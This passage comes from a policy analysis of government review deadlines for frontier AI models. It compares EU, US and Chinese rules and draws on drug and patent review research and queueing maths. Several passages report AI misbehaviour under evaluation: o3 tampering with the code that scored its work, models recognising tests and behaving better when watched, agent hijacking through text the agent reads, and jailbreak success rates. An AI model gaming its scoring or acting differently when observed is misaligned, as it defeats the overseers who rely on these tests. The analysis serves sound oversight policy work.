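Under that chapter, a developer writes a Model Report describing the model, its test results, the safeguards, and the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The developer must send the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. The developer may send the full version up to 15 business days later if it first sends an interim report and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The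 public could then use the model for three weeks before any official sees the complete test results.

The Code covers updates more explicitly than the Chinese rules do. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier case that the model is safe, it must revise the report before releasing the change. The developer judges for itself whether a change is serious enough to require a revision. It must also update the report on its most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions.

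Developers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, and the office does not have to read the report first. Its powers matter mostly after release. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The threat of a fine may make developers more careful before release, but how much more depends on whether the AI Office has enough staff to check what they send.

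### Products that reached Europe late

The best-known European delays came before the AI Act's rules for models took effect, and companies mostly blamed other laws. Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023 after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received enough information about privacy, and launched it there a month later. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and European iPhone users got it the following spring. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold from the EU its next Llama models that could process images, and called European regulation unpredictable.

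Apple and Meta were both campaigning against EU rules at the time and had an interest in blaming them. Even taken at face value, their reasons show that uncertainty about privacy and competition law can delay releases. They are not evidence that notifying the Commission or sending it a Model Report causes delays, and neither duty requires a developer to wait.

### What officials know on release day

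The two regimes would have treated Kestrel, the hypothetical model with a hidden ability to break into hospital equipment, very differently. Chinese reviewers would have kept it offline for perhaps two to six months and used it themselves, partly without filters, but their questions would mostly have been about the content of its answers. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that control of content comes first. The 2024 version of the requirements, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, covered bias, privacy, copyright and the expected answers to questions about China's political system and history. A tester following this list would probably never give Kestrel the tools it would need to attack a hospital.

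The EU's rules are more relevant, because the Code requires developers to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks. But the EU relies on the developer's own assessment. Halden, Kestrel's developer, had missed the problem in its own tests, so its Model Report would have missed it too, and Kestrel would have gone on sale on 1 April as planned. Outside evaluators might have found the flaw. The Code generally expects developers to use them, with exceptions, but CSIS points out that the Act itself does not require it.

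The EU's early notice could still help a government that wanted to test models itself. Reviewers who learn of a model while it is in training can prepare their tests and reserve staff before the model is ready for release, without delaying the developer.

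## Review deadlines and what happens when they expire

China's filing rules give reviewers no deadline, so a chatbot's filing can stay pending indefinitely. The American order of June 2026 gives the government 30 days but does not specify what happens after that. A complete deadline rule specifies what starts the count of days, what pauses it, how long it runs, and what happens if the reviewer has not decided by the end.

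How long a review actually takes can depend heavily on when the clock starts and whether it can pause, though the stated limit gets most of the attention, as it did when industry officials pushed the White House to cut its draft limit from 90 days to 14. Suppose Halden submits its model Kestrel on 1 March under a law that sets a 30-day review. If the clock starts at once and never pauses, the review ends on 31 March, a day before the planned release. If the clock starts only when officials accept the file as complete, which takes them ten days, and pauses for the 12 days Halden spends answering a question, the review ends on 22 April.

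Rules on when the review period starts and pauses prevent a company from handing in a nearly empty file, answering every question slowly and waiting for the time to run out. But they also let a reviewer who is behind schedule gain time by finding a gap in the file.

### When the reviewer misses the deadline

Under some laws, a product may go on sale if the reviewer has not objected by the deadline, a rule called deemed approval. The United States long let new chemicals onto the market this way after 90 days. Other laws treat silence as a refusal, which the applicant can then appeal. In England, a builder who has heard nothing from the local council after eight weeks (13 for large projects) can appeal to a national inspector as if the council had refused permission.

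Many American statutes set deadlines for agencies without specifying a consequence for missing them. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) treats deadlines as one of the simplest ways to control an agency, and one that scholars had studied much less than control over appointments or budgets. The article also covers how courts respond when an agency acts late or not at all. If the agency has not acted, a company can ask a judge to order a decision, but the judge will normally set a new date and leave the decision to the agency. If the agency acts late, its decision usually stands. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Labor Department had missed a 120-day limit for deciding whether a county had misspent federal job-training money. The Supreme Court still let the department pursue the money, because Congress had not said that the department would lose that power by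 acting late.

When a law does not specify what happens if the government misses a review deadline, the product stays off the market if the company needs approval to sell it; otherwise, it goes on sale.

Mastrodimos (2023) calls delay by federal agencies chronic and reports that they have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines. Wu (2025) quotes a 1980 appeals court ruling that such delay can deprive companies, their competitors and the public of "rights and economic opportunities". A court order is a slow remedy, but it still has some value to a drug company that expects to sell its product for many years. An AI developer that releases a new main model about every 69 days could win its case and get a decision on a model it has already replaced. The default rule is therefore likely to determine the final outcome for AI models.

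### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

The best-known test of deemed approval was a drug law that Congress passed in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. It required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that their new drugs were safe. An application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless the agency intervened. The FDA could postpone that date to the 180th day to study the evidence further, but it had to offer the company a hearing before it could refuse an application.

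In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. Kelsey and her colleagues thought the evidence of safety was weak. In November, just before the 60 days ran out, she told Merrell that its application was incomplete. An incomplete application did not count as filed, so a new 60 days began when Merrell sent more data. Kelsey found that version and later ones incomplete too, while the company complained to her superiors.

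Kelsey did not know at first that thalidomide harmed unborn children. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in long-term users. In May she asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November, doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the German manufacturer stopped selling it. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide.

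If Kelsey had let the first 60 days pass, Merrell could have sold the drug in the United States for about a year before the link became known. She used the rule on what starts the clock to prevent approval by default. A busier or more compliant reviewer might not have done so. The delay also gave time for evidence to arrive from countries where people were already taking the drug. That benefit may not carry over to AI, because a frontier model under review is usually new everywhere and a reviewer who simply waits will learn little.

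The review deadline also left a gap because it applied only to sales, and a company could still give an unapproved drug to doctors for trials. Merrell distributed more than two million thalidomide tablets to over 1,000 doctors, many of whom kept poor records or none. The FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States, some of them linked to these tablets. A law on AI models would have a similar gap if it covered public release but let a developer give the model to hundreds of outside "partners" first.

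Congress reversed the default rule in October 1962. Since then, a company has needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug and has had to show that the drug works. The 1962 law gave the agency 180 days to approve an application or offer a hearing, but a missed deadline no longer allowed the company to start selling the drug. Late reviews now delayed companies' sales and patients' access to good drugs, instead of exposing patients to drugs that might be unsafe. By the 1980s, reviews commonly took two years or more.

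### Clocks that run in stages

A law can also set a short deadline for most cases and a longer one for the few that need it, as American merger law does. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and normally wait 30 days. If officials are worried, they can demand documents in a "second request", which extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have complied. Complying often takes months. When either waiting period ends, the companies may merge unless the government sues and a court stops them.

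The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security. It has 45 days for a first review and 45 more for an investigation, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. These periods total at most 120 days, counted from when the committee accepts the companies' notice. When time runs short, companies often withdraw their notice and file it again, which restarts the count. They do this partly because a deal that CFIUS has cleared is generally safe from later reversal, a protection Anthropic did not have for Fable 5.

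A staged clock for AI would let a harmless model leave review after perhaps 30 days and give reviewers longer with one like Kestrel. The system would need a clear test for moving a model to the second stage, because otherwise an overloaded office could send every model there.

### The clocks in American AI bills

Three Senate bills would set very different terms for review, but none has become law. Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in December 2024. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), and Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in July 2026.

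| Bill | What starts the clock | Length | May the developer release before reviewers finish? | Can officials ban a model they find dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney, 2024 | The office accepts the developer's notice | 90 days | Yes, unless later regulations say otherwise | Yes |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | No clock | No limit | Unclear | No express power |
| Warner, July 2026 | The developer gives the NSA access | At least 21 days | Yes, after 21 days | No |

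The Romney bill does not work like an approval system, although it resembles one. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Before deploying one, a developer must run a government-designed test of whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats, and send the results with written notice to a new office in the Commerce Department. The office may, but does not have to, review the model, mainly by judging the developer's own results. It has 90 days from when it accepts the notice, but the bill sets no limit on how long acceptance can take. The office can ban the model only if the review finds that the developer has not reduced these risks enough.

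The bill's notice, review and penalty provisions don't require the developer to wait for the result. Anyone who knowingly deploys a banned model faces up to ten years in prison, but a model still under review is not banned. If Halden sent its notice on 1 March and the office accepted it on 11 March, the review could last until early June, more than two months after Kestrel's planned release. A ban then could still cut off access to a model running on Halden's computers, but it would achieve very little if Halden had published the weights.

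The Secretary of Commerce could close this gap by regulation, because the bill allows rules on the timing of the developer's duties. A rule requiring notice 100 days before release would work much like a waiting period, but the bill does not require such a rule. The bill also does not specify what happens if the office finishes its review late. Officials must announce a ban within five days of completing the review, however long it took, so a ban on day 120 would probably stand under the reasoning in *Brock*. A banned developer could ask for a second review, which may take another 90 days, and appeal to the Secretary, who also has 90 days. The bill expired two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

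Warner's July bill lets the NSA examine a frontier model before release but not block it. At least 21 days before introducing the model into commerce, a developer must hand over its weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA then sends security guidance, which the developer is free to ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the bill does not make release depend on finished tests or provide a way to settle disagreements about the results. Halden could give access on 1 March and release Kestrel on 1 April as planned. The reviewers might well find the hospital problem in that time, since they would be testing the model themselves, but they could not make Halden fix it.

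Under the bill's penalty clause, a developer that misses the access deadline can be fined for the NSA's delay as well as its own. It owes at least $100,000 for each day its model is on the market "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance", and the NSA has no deadline for sending that guidance. Suppose Halden gives access on 20 March, nine days late, and releases Kestrel on 1 April. If the guidance arrives on 30 June, the minimum fine is $9 million, most of it due to the NSA's delay. Halden could avoid the fine by withdrawing Kestrel within seven days of a warning from the Attorney General. A developer that gave access on time should owe nothing even if the guidance never comes, because the fine applies only to those who broke the access rule. The bill would be fairer if it based the fine on how late the access was.

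Warner tried to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would require access 45 days before release. Under this bill, Halden could not release Kestrel before 15 April, two weeks later than planned. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that Warner asked the Senate on 29 September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

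S. 2938 has the highest minimum fine of the three bills in the table and the vaguest timing. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without taking part. Developers would also have to supply code, training data, weights and other information "on request". The fine for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day. But the bill does not define how much a developer must do to count as taking part. On a generous reading, Halden could join the programme, hand over what officials asked for and release Kestrel while they were still testing it. On a strict reading, Halden would have to wait for the final report, for which the bill sets no deadline. Officials could also delay a release by asking for more information each time Halden answered, much as Kelsey did with Merrell. Kelsey had to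 keep asking because she faced a 60-day limit, which this bill does not have.

S. 2938 and the Romney bill would avoid the gap that let Merrell hand out its tablets, because they define deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, which includes a preview for chosen partners. Warner's July bill refers to introducing a model into "interstate or foreign commerce", and it is less clear whether that covers a free preview for a few partners.

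These bills are unlikely to pass this year. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September, but the Speaker had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Cruz was meanwhile negotiating a separate bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block some releases and let companies challenge a block in federal court. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether the draft set a deadline for the government's review. By the end of that month the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Any bill that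 does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Free speech and the right to a prompt decision

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, may limit how long a review in the United States can take. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that blocks speech before a court has found it unlawful. If releasing an AI model counts as speech, a government that requires permission for the release may have to decide quickly.

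The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a Baltimore cinema, showed one without submitting it, although the state agreed that the board would have licensed it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the state's procedure could keep a lawful film off the screen for too long. It held that a censor must, within a short period fixed in advance, either license a film or go to court to stop it. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must rule promptly. In 1971 the justices set specific time limits for cases in which customs officers seized imported material as obscene. They read the law as giving officials 14 days to start a court case and the court 60 days to finish it.

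These rules set a short deadline for review and make release the default. S. 2938 would probably not meet them, because it has no deadline and no court stage. The Romney bill would also have trouble meeting them, because a ban takes effect without a judge and the developer's appeal goes to the Secretary of Commerce. Warner's July bill would come closer, because its wait has a fixed end and officials cannot refuse a release. The 2026 directive on Fable 5 had no end date. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) complained in August that the government and Anthropic had negotiated a resolution "outside of public view".

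It is much less certain that *Freedman* applies to AI models. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model, and the text that people produce with it, but not the weights. They draw on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who challenged a rule that required a government licence to publish his encryption program. A trial court found in 1996 that the program's source code, which people can read, was speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The panel also objected that officials had 90 days to decide on a licence but no time limit once they referred a case to the president. However, its ruling did not extend to object code, the version that only a computer reads, and weights resemble object code more than source code. The ruling is also not binding, because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government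 then relaxed its rules.

Mark and Scher want the government to restrict dangerous models, so they have a reason to play down legal obstacles. However, their case does not depend on the First Amendment leaving model weights unprotected, because they think courts would probably allow an approval system either way, as long as it had proper procedural safeguards. They see administrative law as a bigger obstacle. Congress would have to pass a new statute before an agency could run such a system, and the agency might then write its rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

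A developer could reply that a ban affects more than the weights, because keeping Kestrel offline also stops people from using it to write essays or political speeches. The argument is serious, but courts often allow rules aimed at what software does, even when the software also expresses something. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. In 2002, in a case about permits for rallies in Chicago's parks, the Supreme Court held that *Freedman*'s strict procedure does not apply to permit rules that don't depend on what people want to say.

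The constitutional risk therefore depends heavily on what the reviewers look for. A test of whether Kestrel can break into hospital equipment concerns its function, so a court would probably accept a review of some weeks. If reviewers also judged the model's answers about politics, as China's do, the system would be much harder to defend, and a short deadline alone would not be enough.

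## Whether deadlines make reviews worse

A short deadline protects a developer from an endless review, but it may make the review worse. Critics argue that officials leave many decisions until just before the deadline, examine those cases less carefully, and so let through dangers that a less hurried review would have caught. Researchers have tested this argument mostly on American drug approvals, and they disagree about the results. Studies of patent examiners give clearer evidence of how people act when they have less time. For AI, the evidence is mainly testers' own accounts and problems that surfaced after a short test.

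### The rush before drug deadlines

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between the FDA, Congress and the drug industry. Companies agreed to pay fees, which the FDA used to hire reviewers, and the FDA promised to decide nine out of ten applications on time. It had six months for priority drugs, which treat serious conditions or improve on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest. Congress cut the 12 months to ten in 1997. A missed deadline counts against the FDA's record and could endanger the fees that pay its staff.

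Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)* that drug approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002. They attributed about two-thirds of the fall to the user-fee laws.

The deadlines also bunched the decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated the chance in each month that a drug still under review would be approved. Under the six-month deadline, approval of a priority drug was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four, and 12 times as likely as in month eight. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12 until Congress shortened the deadline, which very likely caused the peak to move to month ten.

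The FDA did not dispute that approvals bunched near the deadline. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

Officials also hurry before dates that are not legal deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that December accounted for 15% of American drug approvals and 21% of those in a group of European and Asian countries, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not abroad, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the West. Cohen and colleagues think that officials like to finish pending work before a break. If so, abolishing legal deadlines would not end the rushing.

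### Whether the rushed drugs did more harm

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in March 2008 by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, used approval times since 1950 to see how deadlines had changed when the FDA approved drugs (Harvard Magazine, *Prescription for Error?*, 2008). It then compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with other drugs approved since the deadlines began. Of the near-deadline drugs, 14% later had a serious safety problem, against 3% of the others. A serious problem meant that the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a boxed warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label.

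The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers and pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter admitted that the team had missed "four or five" boxed warnings but said the FDA's records had gaps too. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs (about 13) and 5% of 226 others (about 11), according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The gap remained after the correction, but with so few cases, a few changes can shift it substantially.

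In a 2012 paper on 337 drugs, Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations by controlling for the disease, the number of earlier drugs for it, priority status, the company's experience and the year. Near-deadline drugs had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The margins of error are very wide. For withdrawals, the paper's standard errors imply a range from about 1.5 to 32 times the odds.

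Three FDA economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, then reanalysed the question in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported that the 2012 data still contained clear errors, and that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once they fixed the data and added further controls. A larger FDA team, Schick, Miller and colleagues, studied 219 drugs from the agency's internal database for *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017). Eleven of the drugs left the market for safety reasons and 30 received new boxed warnings, and the timing of approval predicted neither. Both sides had an interest in the result, FDA staff in defending their agency's reviews and Carpenter in defending his published finding.

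Researchers outside this dispute have found some support for Carpenter. In a study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues that Healio (2017) summarised, drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events of other drugs. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of others, so a quick review is not necessarily careless. The FDA can probably decide quickly when the evidence is simple and reassuring.

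Near-deadline drugs may also differ from the rest before anyone reviews them. If reviewers clear the easy cases early, the cases left near the deadline will tend to be harder and perhaps riskier, even if nobody rushes. Risk also varies with the type of drug. In the 2017 FDA study, priority drugs were about 3.5 times as likely as others to receive a boxed warning later, and according to the study, doctors accept more inherent risk in drugs for serious conditions (Mezher 2017, *FDA Officials*).

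Longer reviews do not reliably produce safer drugs either. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2025), in *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions*, followed 560 new drugs for a median of 12 years, and the FDA took safety action on 23% of them. According to a summary by the trade publication AJMC, the first such action came in about a sixth of the usual time when a review had lasted more than 400 days. Reviewers had presumably taken longer because they saw problems in the evidence.

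Cohen and colleagues dealt with this problem better than the earlier studies by comparing drugs approved in December with others, since the calendar has little to do with how risky a drug is. December drugs had about 20% more reported adverse effects in both the United States and the European Union, though the American result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They were no more novel than other drugs. Drugs with a December due date did not have more adverse effects, as would be expected if companies had been timing risky applications to fall due then. Drugs approved in December also had more reports each in years when officials had left more of their approvals until that month.

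Their estimate of the death toll, at least 1,400 a year, is much weaker. They count every excess report of a death as a death that an unhurried review would have prevented, but such reports record only a suspicion that the drug caused the death.

Together, the drug studies show convincingly that deadlines cause decisions to bunch together. They make it fairly likely that some rushed approvals were worse, but don't establish how much worse.

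### What patients gained from faster approval

Even if deadlines caused some harm, patients also got good drugs earlier. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster approval under the user-fee laws saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to unsafe drugs. That upper limit is deliberately high, since it assumes that the laws caused every safety withdrawal since 1992 and that no patient benefited from the withdrawn drugs. But it leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings.

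These estimates measure the combined effect of giving the FDA more money and stricter deadlines. The agency's drug centre more than doubled its staff between 1981 and 2005. The new reviewers may have produced much of the gain in speed, while the deadlines produced the last-minute rush. A government that copied the deadlines without the extra money could end up with rushed decisions and reviews that are little faster overall.

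### Patent examiners with less time

The weakest part of the drug argument is the claim that officials under time pressure examine cases less carefully. In 2003 FDA staff told government inspectors that they were rushing to finish drug labels, which they write at the end of a review. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisers on fewer drugs after the deadlines began. But they found less consultation on near-deadline drugs in particular only in some of their statistical models.

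Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman found a much better test at the US Patent and Trademark Office, which they used in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). An examiner spends about 19 hours on an average application, but the office expects senior staff to work faster. Each promotion cuts the time allowed per application, so an examiner near the top of the scale gets roughly half as long as a beginner. Frakes and Wasserman could therefore follow the same person doing the same job with less and less time.

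After a promotion, examiners searched less thoroughly for earlier inventions, made fewer of the objections that take long to prepare, and granted more patents. Growing experience probably doesn't explain these changes, because they came at promotion rather than gradually between promotions. The extra patents appeared to be of below-average quality, judging partly by how the same inventions fared at foreign patent offices.

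Less time led to more grants partly because American law entitles an applicant to a patent unless the examiner can show a reason to refuse it, and finding a reason takes work. Reviewers with an access window and the power to stop a release also have to find a problem first. If the developer had to prove that its model was safe, a hurried reviewer could refuse without finding one. The FDA has that option, and between 2002 and 2007 it approved only 36% of standard drug applications on the first attempt. Cohen and colleagues suspect that rushing still leads the FDA to approve more drugs because politicians and the press judge it by how many it approves.

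Rushing can also create more work later. In *Procrastination at the Patent Office?* (2020), Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners finished nearly half of their first reports on applications right before an internal deadline. The main harm from these rushed reports was delay, because examiners had to correct them in later rounds. Reviewers of an AI model could not make such corrections if their review ended for good when the model was released.

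### What short AI tests missed

One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times in 2025 that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. Government testers working at the same pace would have missed them under a 30-day deadline.

METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, said it had tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools. It expected more effort to improve the model's performance. At the time, it estimated that o3 cheated in 1–2% of attempts, for example by tampering with the code that scored its work. In June it reported that o3 had cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts at general software tasks but in 39 of 128 attempts at AI research tasks. Testers with only a few days can try only a few kinds of task, and could easily pick ones on which the model behaves well.

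Government testers have had similar experiences. In July 2025, CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The early access helped CAISI learn how the system worked, but it made its important finding after the release, when it continued its attacks. It found two security flaws that looked useless at first. Its engineers could take over a user's session about half the time by combining these flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent through text it reads. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

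In January 2025, before it became CAISI, the same office reported that the choice of attack greatly affected the results of its tests on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had already examined before release. Existing hijacking attacks succeeded 11% of the time, and new ones that its testers designed for the model succeeded 81% of the time. Making 25 attempts instead of one also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

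Better safeguards make deadlines a bigger problem, because a test of fixed length becomes less likely to find any weakness that remains. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that its experts had needed ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

All these cases have the same bias, since people write about problems that testing missed and rarely about long tests that found nothing new. The cases show that short tests can miss problems, but not how often this happens.

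### More days or better tests

Running the same tests for longer would still miss some failures, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness, it misbehaved somewhat more in some cases.

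In early 2026, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before release. Its testers saw no glaring misbehaviour, but they thought the results meant little because the model's responses so often mentioned being tested. They judged that useful experiments would take a long time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. The problem began with Apollo's method, but the short window left no time to improve it.

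A short deadline can cause testers to miss a flaw, but more time helps only if their tests can reveal it. Suppose a team would need 60 days on average to find a flaw in a model, with the same chance of finding it each day. The chance of finding it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/60), which gives 11% for a week, 39% for 30 days and 78% for 90 days. Three teams working independently for 30 days also have a 78% chance, so a government can sometimes make up for a short deadline by adding teams. But if the model behaves differently under test and the flaw never appears, more days or teams will not help.

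Review offices mostly have to improve their methods between reviews. An office that starts designing its tests when a model arrives will spend much of a 30-day window on preparation. If a permanent team keeps the tests up to date by trying them on models already in public use, the office can spend the window testing the new model.

The bypass that led to the Fable 5 shutdown is hard to attribute to either limit, since it surfaced within three days of the launch despite thousands of hours of earlier testing. Outsiders may have tried something the testers had not thought of, in which case a wider range of testers would have helped more than a longer review period.

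### Clocks that cause less harm

The patent findings apply to AI better than the drug findings do. Patent examiners and AI testers both search for problems under a tight time limit, and usually let an application or model through if they find none. FDA reviewers have months, and they mainly judge evidence that a company has spent years collecting. AI testers have to produce much of their evidence during the review, so a short deadline probably hurts their work more. A government can't use the drug or patent figures to estimate how many dangerous models a 30-day limit would let through.

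Some of the damage comes from how a deadline works rather than from its length. Under the user-fee system, a drug review counts as late whether it misses the deadline by one day or by many, so FDA officials have a strong reason to hurry before the deadline and little reason to hurry after it. A law on AI could instead require the agency to record how late each review is, and allow one extension of fixed length if the reviewers give a specific reason in writing. The FDA can already add three months when a company submits major new material during a review.

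Reviewers also need time set aside at the end of the review. FDA staff complained most about the final steps, when they wrote warnings and consulted advisers. In a 30-day review, testing could stop on day 22, leaving eight days to judge the results and agree on safeguards with the developer. This would work only if the developer also stopped changing the model by day 22, or gave reviewers more time if it made later changes.

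Reviewers should also be free to report that their tests were inconclusive, as Apollo in effect did. If the only choices are to clear a model or to stop it, a reviewer with weak evidence on the last day will be tempted to clear it. An inconclusive result could lead automatically to a limited release while testing continues.

Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies for the December rush. One is to cap each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months. This would suit AI badly because developers choose when to release models, and their main releases sometimes come close together. Anthropic's came on 1 September 2026 and OpenAI's on 3 September, so 30-day reviews of both would have ended in the same week.

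The other remedy is a "holding tank", in which drugs approved during a rush get one more check before they reach the market. For a model that runs on its developer's computers, that check could come after release, perhaps 30 days later, and the government could have the power to restrict the model if it failed. The release would go ahead on time, and testers could use what the public had found by then. For a model with published weights, the second check would have to come before release.

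## How queues form and how many reviewers are needed

Even when a deadline limits how long a review may last, a model may have to wait for its review to begin. If every team is busy when Halden submits Kestrel, the model joins a backlog, and a 30-day window can run out before anyone has tested it. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows that an office with almost enough staff can be much slower than one with slightly more than enough.

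### Little's law and spare capacity

In 1961 the American operations researcher John Little proved that the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each spends there (*L* = *λW*). The rule holds for any stable system, regardless of the order in which it handles items. CAISI has completed about two evaluations a month, so if each took a month, it had two under way on average. Outsiders can also use the rule to estimate roughly a backlog that an agency does not publish. China completed about 50 filings a month in 2026. If the two-month average that Beijing reports held for the whole country, about 100 services were in the process at any time.

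The length of the wait, which Little's law does not predict, depends largely on utilisation, the share of the reviewers' available time that incoming work takes up. Suppose an office receives 48 submissions a year, and each occupies one team for 30 days on average. That number of submissions is twice CAISI's recent pace, and about what nine developers would send if each released a main model every 69 days. The work would take 1,440 team-days a year. Four teams working all year can supply 1,460, so utilisation would be about 99%.

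Queues form because submissions come irregularly and some reviews run long. Four teams would never keep anyone waiting if a model arrived every 7.6 days and each review took exactly 30 days. In practice, the office has only 20 spare team-days a year to clear the backlog from busy months, and it cannot save the days when a team sits idle in a quiet month.

For an office with a single team and random arrivals, the average wait is the average review length multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is utilisation, the share of the team's time spent on reviews. With 30-day reviews, the wait is 30 days at 50% utilisation, 120 at 80%, 270 at 90% and 570 at 95%. The wait rises steeply because the formula divides by the share of time left free, so going from 90% to 95% halves that share and roughly doubles the wait.

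### Four, five or six teams

The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published the formula for several servers working in parallel in 1917, to help telephone companies decide how many lines they needed. For *N* teams it is:

average wait = *C* × average review length ÷ (*N* − *a*)

Here *a* is the load, the average number of teams busy at once (1,440 ÷ 365, or 3.95), and *C* is the chance that a new model finds every team occupied. *C* equals *X* ÷ (*X* + *Y*). *X* represents the cases where all teams are busy and equals (*a*^*N* ÷ *N*!) × *N* ÷ (*N* − *a*). *Y* represents the cases where at least one team is free and is the sum of *a*^*k* ÷ *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *N* − 1. With five teams, *C* is 0.53, so the average wait is 0.53 × 30 ÷ 1.05, or about 15 days.

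| Teams | Submissions a year | Utilisation | Chance of having to wait | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 98.6% | 97% | 531 days |
| 5 | 48 | 78.9% | 53% | 15 days |
| 6 | 48 | 65.8% | 27% | 4 days |
| 5 | 57.6 (20% more) | 94.7% | 87% | 98 days |

Adding a fifth team cuts the average wait by more than 500 days, while adding a sixth cuts it by only 11 more. With five teams, however, a 20% increase in submissions would raise the average wait from 15 days to 98. The wait would rise by the same amount if a fifth of the models failed and came back for a second full review.

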